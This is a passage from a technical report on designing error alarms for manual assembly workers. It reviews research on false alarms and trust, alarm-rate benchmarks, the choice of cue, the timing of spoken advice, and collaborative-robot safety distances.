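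Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike and both kinds of error are equally harmful. If 75% of alarms are true and someone responds to a random 75% of them, they correctly respond to 56% of all alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and correctly ignore another 6% (0.25 × 0.25), so they are right about 62% of the time. Responding to every alarm would make them right 75% of the time. If only 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is better by the same margin. A worker who ignores a mostly wrong alarm may therefore be behaving sensibly, so retraining the worker is unlikely to help.

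People's responses may slow sharply when the share of true alarms falls below a certain level. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Those figures come from one task, so they are only a hint of what to expect at an assembly bench.

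The order of true and false alarms matters as well. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people in a driving simulator that warned them to make way for an ambulance or police car. Each driver received three warnings, one of them false. At their first true warning, drivers who had not yet had a false one held up the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds, compared with 8.45 seconds for drivers whose first warning was false. By the last warning, when both groups had already had one false and one true warning, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds.

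One false warning at the start therefore did a lot of harm, though the harm didn't last. A plant that switches on a new system and corrects the threshold over the following weeks will give workers the least accurate alarms first. It should do the early tuning with the alarms silent.

### Whether the worker can check the alarm

Manzey's group ran four experiments with 256 students in all, using a simulated quality-control job. Software checked containers of a chemical and showed a green light for a good container and a red one for a bad container. The student could send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing an arithmetic task. In every condition, the software caught 80% of the bad containers and gave false alarms on 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were bad, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were right.

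| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Acted on about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked nearly all |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked most |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most |

Of the 35 students who couldn't check their alarms and whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. When students could check, they rarely ignored alarms, and those with the least precise alarms made the right decision after 98% of them. Ignoring became more common again when a third task added to the workload, and three of the 12 students with the least precise alarms ignored over 90% of them.

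Checking reduced the students' output. Among those whose alarms were right half the time or less, students who could check completed 19% fewer arithmetic orders than those who couldn't. Measuring only how many alarms people answered would not have revealed this loss.

At a bench, checking an alarm often takes much less than eight seconds, because the worker is holding the part and can look at it. This suggests that many workers would keep checking wrong-part alarms even when most were false, unless the pace of the line rushed them. They can't check torque, glue or a hidden seal by eye. When people can't verify an alarm and a miss would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond every time. At the bench, that could mean always retightening the screw, or using a gauge that shows whether the alarm is correct.

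Checking an alarm also takes time, and a predictive warning leaves the worker very little. The tangram system of Mokhtar and colleagues gives them just over half a second to change course. A worker who has learned to look before stopping will probably have placed the part by then, even if they never ignore an alarm. Low precision may therefore harm warnings given before a mistake more than those given after it.

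### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means trusting that all is well when it is silent. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in 2001 and expected the two to be largely separate, because false alarms give people reason to doubt the alarm and misses give them reason to doubt its silence.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) tested how false alarms affect people's response in an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. In three of the four groups, a computer voice alerted them. One voice was always right, one gave false alarms in 32 trials, and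 one failed to alert students in 32 trials when it should have.

| Voice | Failures announced | False alarms | Average response time | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students who heard many false alarms responded more slowly and less accurately than those with no voice. When an alarm was true, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 for the group with many misses. They seem to have read the gauge themselves before answering. They also made more joystick errors than the group whose voice was always right on trials when the voice stayed silent, although the voice they heard never missed a failure. The false alarms had apparently made them trust its silence less too.

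Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, which is convincing for the gauge. On the joystick task, the false-alarm group had a larger average error than the miss group (243 versus 182), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The false-alarm group also heard 72 announcements, compared with only eight for the miss group, so the interruptions themselves may explain part of the harm.

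More importantly for assembly, failures that the alarm missed stayed visible on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, and the students in the miss group caught 95% of them. An assembly worker doesn't have 18 seconds to notice that a part is about to land on glue. The experiment shows that false alarms impair performance more than misses do, but whether they cost a plant more depends on what a missed mistake costs.

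Manzey's group found no clear sign that false alarms weakened trust in silence, but they hadn't designed their experiments to detect this. They found that people who can check are sensitive to small changes in how often silence is right. In the second experiment, when green lights were right 98% of the time, students hardly checked them. At 93%, they checked about 40%. With the extra task in the fourth experiment, students checked only about 9%.

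Workers may find it hard to learn how far to trust the system when it stays silent. If one part in a hundred were wrong, the tangram software's silence would be correct 99.7% of the time, mainly because the worker rarely makes mistakes. The software would still miss 23 of every 100 mistakes, and the worker might learn of those mistakes days later or never. Workers notice a false alarm at once, because they are holding the right part. Dixon and colleagues suggest this difference in visibility as one reason false alarms do so much damage. A plant should tell workers the system's recall, the share of mistakes it catches, because they will mostly learn only its false-alarm rate from experience.

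### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best field evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five control centres, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

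This evidence comes from experienced people doing real work, which is an advantage over the student experiments. But five centres are few for detecting a modest effect, and the controllers' early responses suggest why the result may not transfer to assembly. Controllers are already watching the aircraft, and the alert often confirms a problem they have seen, whereas a worker reaching for the wrong cover usually hasn't noticed anything wrong and so depends much more on the alarm.

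The air traffic studies also show why the share of unanswered alarms is a poor measure of distrust. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covers several kinds of alert, controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of collision alerts at en-route centres and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. Ignoring a nuisance alert may be good judgement, so a plant has to look at responses to true alarms to find distrust.

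### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have studied the problem most, and the harm there is severe. According to Zhu's group, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related injuries to patients between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reports the case of a patient who died of breathing trouble after staff switched off the alarms following surgery and did not switch them back on.

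Bråberg's group reviewed 13 studies of intensive-care nurses. In one, alarms averaged 150 to 400 a day, most of them false, and 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The 93% is a share of nurses and doesn't show how often each one silenced alarms. The review has no count of how many alarms staff silenced.

Much of the other evidence also relies on what nurses say about themselves. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and listed 27 uses of some method for measuring alarm fatigue:

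| Method | Uses |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 16 |
| Observation or direct measurement, such as response times | 6 |
| Laboratory tasks | 4 |
| Interviews | 1 |

The laboratory tasks came from only two studies. Neither review excluded weak studies, which is normal for reviews that map a field.

Another difficulty is that the definition of alarm fatigue that Michels and colleagues propose combines many alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced responsiveness. A nurse could be exhausted by the noise and still answer every alarm promptly, or feel fine and ignore most of them, so a high score on a strain questionnaire doesn't show that responses have slowed. The reviews are good evidence that frequent alarms distress people and that staff silence them, but weaker evidence about how response changes with each additional false alarm.

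Experience doesn't have a consistent effect either. Some studies reviewed by Michels's group found more alarm fatigue among more experienced staff, and others found less. Zhu's findings on nurses suggest that experience can bring useful habits, such as replacing an infusion just before it runs out so the pump doesn't sound. A good assembly worker might also learn to avoid alarms, but this could mean holding parts in clear view of the camera, which helps the software but not the assembly.

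### How many alarms control rooms allow

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have had numerical guidance on alarm rates for decades, mainly in EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks for the average number of alarms reaching one operator in steady operation. The last column converts them to an eight-hour shift.

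| Average rate | EEMUA 191's assessment | Alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable | Over 480 |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding | 240 |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable | 96 |
| Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable | Under 48 |

ISA-18.2 gives similar figures. About six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage. The standard also defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an *alarm flood*, and a plant should be in that state less than 1% of the time.

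By these benchmarks, the tangram software's 0.74 false alarms a minute would be too demanding. Even at the strictest setting Wen and colleagues tested, their PROVIA software's 0.1 false alarms a minute use up the whole "very likely acceptable" allowance, leaving no room for alarms about real mistakes.

The comparison is rough because the benchmarks come largely from practical experience with control-room operators, who may need several minutes to diagnose an alarm and act on it. An assembly worker can check a cover in a second or two, so workers might tolerate more alarms at a bench. But the benchmarks also assume that the alarms deserve a response. They limit the operator's workload and don't set a minimum precision, so a system could stay at five alarms an hour even if every alarm were false. A plant needs separate limits on the alarm rate and the share of alarms that are false.

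### What carries over to a bench

There is little direct evidence from factories. Manzey's inspection task resembles assembly more than the hospital and aviation work does, but it was a computer simulation with students who spent less than half an hour on the main trials. The Bonn block and tangram trials used real hand movements but lasted one session. None of these experiments measured how a worker's response to the same alarm changes over months.

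Assembly workers probably also respond less to alarms that are usually wrong, especially when they are busy or can't check them. The size of the effect in other settings doesn't carry over to assembly, and neither does any particular precision below which people stop responding.

Three differences probably matter most. First, a bench alarm concerns what the worker's own hands are doing, so a false one contradicts what they can see and feel, and may seem like an accusation. This could make distrust grow faster than in a control room. Second, the alarms come every few minutes from the same source, about the same few parts, so workers may learn which ones are worth heeding and ignore only the rest. Third, practised workers' mistakes are mostly slips, which they usually don't suspect, so they have the least reason to believe an alarm when it is true.

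A plant can easily measure some of this by comparing how quickly a worker first reacts to true and false alarms in the first week and in the tenth. If reactions slow equally for both, distrust or dulled perception is likely. If they slow only for false alarms, the worker may have learned to tell the two apart, which is no cause for concern.

### Fewer alarms

Removing false alarms addresses most of the four processes at once. Bråberg's group cite a study in which training in alarm management, including settings adjusted to each patient, reduced false alarms and nurses' alarm fatigue. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which an analysis of how faults cause one another cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%, and another case in which two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day flood. Those two results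 concern the number of alarms and don't show how much better people responded afterwards.

The same approach works at a bench, where one misread part can set off several alarms. If the software wrongly records a front cover as a rear one, it may flag that cover, then the correct one, then the tie rods. One message about the first doubtful reading is enough. If the same alarm sounds on ten units in a row, the most likely cause is a new batch of parts, a moved camera or a wrong instruction. The system should stop repeating the alarm to the worker and notify whoever maintains the software.

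Alarms that sound when nobody is working are worth removing first. Bråberg and colleagues report that alarms from empty rooms or disconnected patients can cut response rates by up to half. The equivalent at an assembly bench is an alarm during cleaning, rework or a trial build, so the system should pause during these activities.

Letting each person adjust the alarms is less certain to help. According to Herdt's group, operators who can change the alarm limits sometimes miss more events, and adjusting them adds work.

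### Alarms that show how sure the system is

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, uses two or more levels to show how likely a problem is. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that such alarms improve decisions considerably when people have no other information. At a bench, this evidence applies best to steps the worker can't check by eye.

Suppose a system gives 100 alarms a shift, and ten are correct. If its scores are good, it might sort the alarms into 20 strong ones, of which eight are correct, and 80 weak ones, of which two are correct. The strong alarms would then have a precision of 40%, compared with 10% for all the alarms together and 2.5% for the weak ones. The plant could use a tone for the strong alarms and a small steady light for the weak ones. It could also drop the weak alarms entirely, which would avoid 78 false alarms but lose two correct ones.

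Grading warnings adds no information, so it can't help when a detector's high scores are as unreliable as its low ones. Each level also gives the worker something else to interpret, which may be why the continuous tone in the tangram trial was more demanding than a single warning. Two levels are probably enough for a warning that leaves half a second to react.

### Holding back what the person has already noticed

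An alarm about something the person already knows is a nuisance even when it is correct. Herdt's group tried to prevent such alarms with an eye tracker. Twenty-four engineering students watched a simulated plant for readings about to leave their limits while controlling a water tank. If a student had looked at the relevant reading at least twice in the few seconds before the alarm, and the reading's behavior suggested that the student expected trouble, the system muted the sound and showed only an outline.

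The students preferred the muted alarms to standard ones, but they did not control the tank significantly better with them. The eye tracker had some success in detecting when students expected an alarm, since they correctly predicted alarms more often when the system had muted them.

The method would be risky for wrong parts. In a control room, someone who keeps looking at a rising temperature probably knows that it is rising. A worker about to fit the wrong cover is also looking straight at it, but believes it is the right one. A hand that stops or turns back is better evidence that the worker has noticed the mistake, but waiting for it uses up warning time.

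### Removing useless alarms regularly

Alarms accumulate because each one looks reasonable when somebody adds it, and few people want to be responsible for deleting one. Process plants deal with this through *alarm rationalisation*, in which a team asks what the operator is supposed to do about each alarm, on the principle that a signal requiring no action should not be an alarm.

A few messages often account for most of the alarms. ISA-18.2 suggests that the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the total. A bench with only a dozen different messages can't meet that target, but ranking them by frequency is still useful. Each month, someone can list how many times each message sounded, what share of those alarms were correct, and what share of the correct ones the worker acted on. There is little evidence that this restores attention, but the review takes little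 effort.

A message with low precision needs a higher threshold or a different check. A message that is usually right but that workers rarely act on should be discussed with them, because they may already be correcting the mistake at the next step. Rare alarms take longer to judge, since a message about a missing guard may sound only twice a year and still be worth keeping.

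## Choosing a light, a sound, a vibration or a spoken message

Once a plant has decided which alarms to keep, a designer has to choose a form for each. Workers at a bench have busy hands, look at a small area and are often surrounded by noise, so they may miss a cue that works well in an office. The table compares five common forms. Its entries are judgements, and the experiments below test some of them.

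| Cue | The worker may miss it if | Time to take in | Risk of startling | Do colleagues notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the part or bin | A hand covers it | Short, because its place is the message | Low | Only if they look over |
| Text or picture on a screen | They are watching their hands | A glance plus reading | Low | If they can see the screen |
| Tone | The hall is loud | Short, but it carries little meaning | High if loud and sudden | Yes |
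| Vibration in a glove or wristband | A power tool is shaking the same hand | Short, once they have learned its meaning | Moderate | No |
| Speech | The hall is loud | As long as the sentence | Moderate | Yes |

### Noise, ear protection and colour

Workers can hear a tone wherever they are looking, as long as it stands out from the noise. A common rule of thumb is to make a warning about 15 decibels louder than its surroundings, so in a hall at 80 decibels the tone would have to reach about 95 at the worker's ear. A sudden sound that loud may startle the worker, and people at the next benches will hear it too.

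Earmuffs muffle the noise and the tone together, so a worker who can hear a tone over the noise without them usually still can with them. High-pitched tones are the exception, because earmuffs block high sounds more than low ones, and long exposure to noise damages people's hearing of high sounds first. Speech is harder to understand for the same reason, since many words differ only in a quiet, high-pitched consonant. Earphones, which Simeone and colleagues used at their bench, would bring the message closer to the ear. But Funk (2016), in *Augmented Reality at the Workplace*, notes that most companies' safety rules forbid headphones during assembly.

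Noise doesn't mask a light or a vibration. Roughly one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, so a system that marks the right bin in green and the wrong one in red should also use a symbol or a different shape. Vibration is private and leaves the eyes free, but the worker has to wear a device, and people feel gentle touches less well on a moving hand.

### A light, a tone and a vibrating glove

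Funk compared three cues that warn workers when they reach into the wrong bin. A projector shone red light on the bin, a directional speaker played a tone audible only at that bench, or a work glove vibrated at the index and ring fingers. Nine students first rated three versions of each cue. The only significant difference was that they rated a pulsing light, which took half a second to reach full brightness, lower than a steady or blinking one. Among the sounds and vibrations, they rated a deep tone and a vibration that alternated between the fingers highest, but those differences could be due to chance.

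Sixteen other students, all men aged 19 to 24, then built a six-brick Duplo model with each of the preferred versions. The system didn't show which bin was right, so they had to find it by trying, and they averaged at least eight errors with each cue. Funk collected ratings and did not compare speed or errors.

Kosch, Kettner and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Tactile, Auditory, and Visual Assembly Error-Feedback for Workers with Cognitive Impairments*, measured speed with 16 employees of a sheltered workshop. The error signals were a red light over the whole work area for 2.5 seconds, a 2-second tone and a 1.2-second vibration from a glove. Each task used 24 bricks. Four people dropped out because they didn't want to wear the glove, which left 12.

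| Cue | Overall rating (7 is best) | Loss of privacy (7 is worst) | Distraction (7 is worst) | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating glove | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 575 |
| Red light | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 434 |
| Tone | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 445 |
| *Who* | *Funk's students* | *Funk's students* | *Funk's students* | *Kosch's workers* |

Only the privacy ratings differed significantly. The tone made the students feel exposed, even though the speaker kept it at their own bench. One said that anyone standing nearby "will immediately know that I made an error". Kosch's workers hardly minded, because supervisors normally watch their work and point out mistakes anyway. How much privacy matters seems to depend on the workplace, so a plant should ask its own workers.

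The workshop employees were slowest with the glove, which was the students' favourite. The 141-second difference between the glove and the light was significant, while the tone did not differ significantly from either. The length of the signal can't explain the difference, because it would take more than a hundred buzzes to fill 141 seconds. Some people didn't feel the vibration, others found it unpleasant, and the glove may also have hampered their fingers. The tone frightened three of the 12. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the cues.

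Neither experiment shows how much any of these cues helps, because neither had a condition without error feedback. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020), a dissertation that describes the workshop experiment, says this condition was left out because earlier studies had already found error feedback useful for such workers. Both experiments also used toy bricks and short sessions. They are fair evidence that people differ a great deal in what they tolerate, but weak evidence that any one cue is best.

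### One cue or several

Funk suggests combining vibration and light, the combination students rated highest (4.5), though they rated the light alone (4.6) and the glove alone (4.9) higher. All three cues together scored 3.4, and one student called it "too much feedback". Heinz (2018) similarly reports that one main cue with one supporting cue often works better than three or more.

A second cue makes sense as a backup, for example a light for when a grinder drowns out the tone. It can also do a different job from the first. In *Multimodal Feedback for Handheld Tool Guidance* (2026), people worked faster with an augmented-reality picture alone than with the picture plus wrist vibration. But they found the picture alone more demanding, and some weren't sure they had reached the target. The vibration reassured them. At a bench, a light could mark the right hole and a short buzz could confirm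 that the screwdriver is in it.

Mokhtar and colleagues found no significant difference between sound and picture in their block-stacking trial. This result probably doesn't apply well to a factory, because people worked in a closed room with the monitor 90 cm in front of them.

### Error messages projected onto the bench

A written message, unlike a red light or a buzz, can explain what went wrong. Two small experiments tested such messages with almost the same set-up. In *Error Communication in Manual Assembly Through a Projection-Based Assistance System*, Markus, Daling and colleagues (2024) asked 12 students and staff at RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, to build a toy truck from 27 parts, with instructions projected onto the bench. Six people moved through the steps with arrows. For the other six, a researcher behind a wall watched their hands by camera and changed the slides,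 though they believed software was checking their work. After a mistake, this group saw a message with a correction instead of the next step.

Rodríguez-Gasca, Queiroz and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brasília with 12 people who had never done assembly work (*Evaluation of Feedback in Manual Assembly Assistance Systems*, 2024).

| Average per person | Aachen, no messages | Aachen, messages | Brasília, no messages | Brasília, messages |
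|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 8.5 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Errors | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Usability score (of 100) | 88 | 77 | – | – |

The messages made no significant difference to time or errors in Aachen. In Brasília they appear to have nearly halved the average time, but the average without messages includes two people who gave up after 18 and 26 minutes. (The paper's text gives the difference between the averages as 52 seconds, but its list of individual times gives 340 seconds.) People who finished the truck took an average of 7.9 minutes without messages and 6.7 with them. A rank test on all 12 times gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could easily explain the difference.

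Markus and colleagues suggest that the messages helped little because people could easily notice their mistakes at a later step and undo them. A better test would use a mistake that the next step hides, such as a missing seal. If the messages did help in Brasília, they may mainly have helped people who were stuck.

The lower usability score in Aachen was significant. The researchers think that the surveillance may have intimidated people, or that the messages weren't well designed. But people with arrows could also move through the slides at their own pace, while the others had to wait for the system to move on. Giving both groups the arrows would show whether the messages themselves were the problem.

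The team in Brasília prepared messages for seven specific mistakes and a general one for anything else. In the group that saw messages, six of the 18 mistakes matched none of those seven, even though the researchers had chosen the truck themselves. A plant should therefore expect to rewrite its messages after the first weeks of use.

### A cue can take more time than it lasts

After noticing a cue, a worker may look around, check something or think about it, which takes time from the job. Chang (2025) measured this loss with 105 students from construction courses. They laid blocks in a mixed-reality building site, using a real lifting machine, while three drones came by to inspect their work, announce a design change and deliver mortar. Each student worked for seven minutes with an AI assistant and seven minutes without. The assistant announced each drone and its direction by sound and picture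 but did not check the bricklaying.

With the assistant, students first looked at a drone after 7.3 seconds, compared with 13.3 seconds without it. But they laid 16.1 bricks a minute instead of 22.2, a drop of 28%. Over seven minutes, that is about 43 fewer bricks, or nearly two minutes of work at the normal pace. With three drones, they lost almost 40 seconds per announcement, far longer than it takes to hear or read one.

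The students hardly noticed this. On scales of one to five, they rated the assistant 4.4 for usefulness and only 1.8 for visual distraction. Chang thinks the drones themselves distracted the students, once the assistant had drawn attention to them. Some students ignored the inspection drone after its announcement, perhaps because it didn't require them to do anything. A bench cue that prompts no action is therefore a good candidate for removal. A trial should count finished units as well as ask people whether the cue bothered them.

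The experiment always presented the sound and picture together, so it can't show which did more harm. A wrong-part cue concerns the work itself, so it should distract workers less than a passing drone, and the loss may be smaller at an assembly bench.

### Why spoken advice often ends too late

Speech leaves the eyes and hands free and can name the exact problem, but a spoken message takes time to deliver. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) studied recordings in which a human instructor talks someone wearing a head-mounted camera through tasks such as furniture assembly, and tested how well software could take the instructor's place. The table gives averages for remarks that told the person to do something. The time left when a remark ends is the time left when it starts minus the remark's length.

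| Speaker | Words per remark | Starts before the person acts | Lasts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructors | 8 | 4.7 s | 3.1 s | 1.7 s before |
| Kim's trained model | 8 | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 1.6 s before |
| Text assistant with an added voice | 17 | 5.9 s | 6.4 s | 0.4 s after |
| OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | 52 | 4.3 s | 20.4 s | 16.1 s after |

The text assistant started earlier than the instructors but finished late, because its sentences were twice as long. In 62% of cases it was still talking when the person began the action, compared with 24% for Kim's model. Kim assumed that the computer turned text into speech instantly, so a real system would finish even later. The row for gpt-realtime-2 covers only 22 remarks, because that model rarely spoke unless the person did.

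These figures cover only remarks that began close to when an instructor spoke, and the software missed most of those moments. The people in the recordings also couldn't hear the software. A worker who hears a voice start might wait for the sentence to end, which would make the advice less late but slow the work.

The instructors had nearly five seconds to speak, which is rarely possible in bench assembly. Their pace works out at roughly 0.37 seconds a word. At that pace, "stop" takes about 0.4 seconds, "wrong part" 0.7, "take the blue one" 1.5 and "that's the rear cover, take the front one" 2.9. Only the two shortest messages would finish within the 0.81 seconds that a practised worker takes to pick up and place a light part, and even those would leave little or no time to react.

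People can respond before a sentence ends, so the useful words should come first. "Rear cover, wrong" is clumsy English but better than "you seem to have picked up the rear cover". Recorded phrases are also safer than sentences composed by a model, because the designer knows how long each one lasts. One version of Kim's model failed to stop properly in 47 of 1,090 remarks, and once repeated itself in Chinese for more than six minutes. It also checked only once a second whether to speak, which is too slow to stop a worker's hand while it is carrying a part.

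### Stop, wrong part, or take the blue one

"Stop" is the quickest message and doesn't require the worker to choose between actions. But it doesn't tell them what is wrong, so they may search the whole bench. It can also be bad advice, since a worker whose hand is already in a robot's path needs to move it away. The word is best kept for dangers, because a worker who hears "stop" every time they fit the wrong cover may learn that it seldom matters and respond too slowly when a hand is under the press.

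A worker who hears "wrong part" knows where to look and can check whether the alarm is right. Practised workers usually know which part they wanted, so they need nothing more. But the software must be able to identify the mistake, which Chen's cooking model often failed to do. If the software can locate the mistake but not identify it, "check the cover" is a better message.

The spoken message "Take the blue one" helps a learner most because it gives the next action, but it takes the longest to say and the important word comes third. If it is shortened to "blue", the worker may think that blue is the mistake. Colour names are also unreliable, as ten of the 12 people in the experiment by Kosch and colleagues had trouble telling bricks of similar colours apart. Lighting up the right bin gives the same instruction without words.

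Simple pictures may also work better than detailed ones. In another of Funk's experiments, 62 workshop employees with cognitive or mental impairments assembled a clamp with one of three kinds of projected instructions or none. Those who saw only the outline of the part, projected where it belonged, averaged 77 seconds and 0.9 errors. Those who saw a video averaged 110 seconds and 1.5 errors, and those without instructions averaged 107 seconds and 2.5 errors. These differences could be due to chance, but people with the outline found the task significantly less mentally demanding than those with no instructions. Two more people had to stop because the videos frightened them.

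An explanation should usually wait until the worker has put the part down, their hands are empty and nothing is moving. Even a three-second sentence may make a worker lose their place, as interruptions of about that length did in the study by Altmann and colleagues. Text has the advantage of staying on the bench until the worker is ready to read it. If the explanation is spoken, the worker needs a way to replay it.

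Some explanations have to appear before the worker starts correcting the mistake. If the tie rods must come off in a certain order, for example, the worker needs to know that before picking up the wrench. The text should disappear after the correction. In a long-term study, Funk found that continuous instructions harmed the performance of both experienced and inexperienced workers.

### Matching the cue to the moment

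The table combines urgency and phase for a hypothetical bench with steady noise. Its entries are judgements, so a plant should test them with its own workers and tools.

| Urgency | Phase | Cue | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to the person | Any | Stop the machine, then give a tone and light used only for danger | The machine can stop before the worker reacts, and a separate signal keeps its meaning |
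| About a second | Reaching into the wrong bin, hand empty | Red light and a symbol on the bin | The worker is probably already looking there, and the place explains the mistake |
| Half a second | Carrying a light part towards glue or a snap fit | Short, deep tone without words | The worker may not be looking at a light, and a sentence would end too late |
| Can wait a few seconds | Carrying or lowering a heavy part | Nothing until it rests, then a light on the part and "wrong housing" | A cue during the lift could loosen the grip or draw the eyes away |
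| Can wait a second or two | Driving an ordinary screw | Nothing until the worker releases the trigger, then a light beside the screw | The tool hides vibration and sound, and a glance away can let the bit slip |
| Several seconds | Loose part in place, not yet fastened | Steady light on the part and short text | The mistake is easy to undo, so there is no reason to use a sound that colleagues can hear |
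| Before the next step covers it | Skipped glue, seal or final tightening | Short tone, then text naming the missed step | The product doesn't show what is missing, so the worker can't work it out from a light alone |
| No hurry | Hands empty after a repeated mistake | Projected outline or short explanation, with speech on request | The worker can take it in at their own pace |
| Confirmation only | Tool at a hole the worker can't see well | Brief buzz at the wrist before the tool starts | It tells the worker that the tool is in place without another look at a screen |

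## When a robot or tool stops or steers the worker's action

A light or tone helps only if the worker notices it and responds, whereas a physical intervention works without the worker's cooperation.

*Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* lists four ways of making a cobot safe. The cobot can stop whenever someone enters its workspace, slow down as someone comes closer, keep the force of any contact within tolerable limits, or move only while a person guides it by hand. These functions depend on where people are, not on whether they are assembling the product correctly. Tools that lock and devices that move a worker's limb intervene in the assembly work itself.

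### Slowing and stopping as a person comes near

In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor measures how far away people are and the robot adjusts its speed accordingly. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual industrial version, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows when they enter a yellow zone and stops when they enter a red one.

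The red zone has to be large enough for the robot to come to rest before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, gives the *protective separation distance*:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *M*

Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T*ᵣ is the system's reaction time, *T*ₛ is the robot's stopping time and *B* is its braking distance. *M* combines the distance a hand can get into the zone before the sensor detects it with the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

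Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot then takes another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 m to stop, and the margins add up to 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
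| Robot's braking distance | given | 0.20 |
| Margins | given | 0.20 |
| **Total** | | **1.30** |

The 1.6 m/s is a brisk walking pace, which engineers use when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. It accounts for more than 60% of the distance here. Each extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 26 cm. Slowing the robot helps most, and at 0.5 m/s with the same braking strength, the distance falls to 0.78 m.

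*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a much shorter distance, 0.236 m before most of the margins are added, for a cobot arm moving at 5 m/s. But that figure is based on the arm stopping in 0.1 seconds and only 5 cm. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the 0.236 m to about 0.44 m. A buyer should check that a supplier's stopping time and stopping distance are consistent.

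A robot's speed can change gradually with its distance from a person, rather than in steps. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, studied two factory cells where speed rises in a straight line from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one. They point out that a safety assessor can easily understand this straight-line relationship. With boundaries at 1.3 and 2.3 m, a robot would run at half speed when the person is 1.8 m away.

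An assembly worker's hands are usually well within 1.3 m of the product, so a robot with these settings would stand still whenever the worker was at the bench. Separation monitoring suits a robot with its own area that people enter only occasionally. A robot that hands over parts needs a different kind of protection.

### Limiting the force of a contact

*Power and force limiting* lets the robot touch people, provided that it can't hurt them. The robot's top speed then depends on its mass and shape and on the force and pressure that the specification allows for each body part (*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, 2022).

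The specification treats the body as a spring. If *F* is the allowed force, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *μ* the combined mass of the robot and the body part, the speed limit is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

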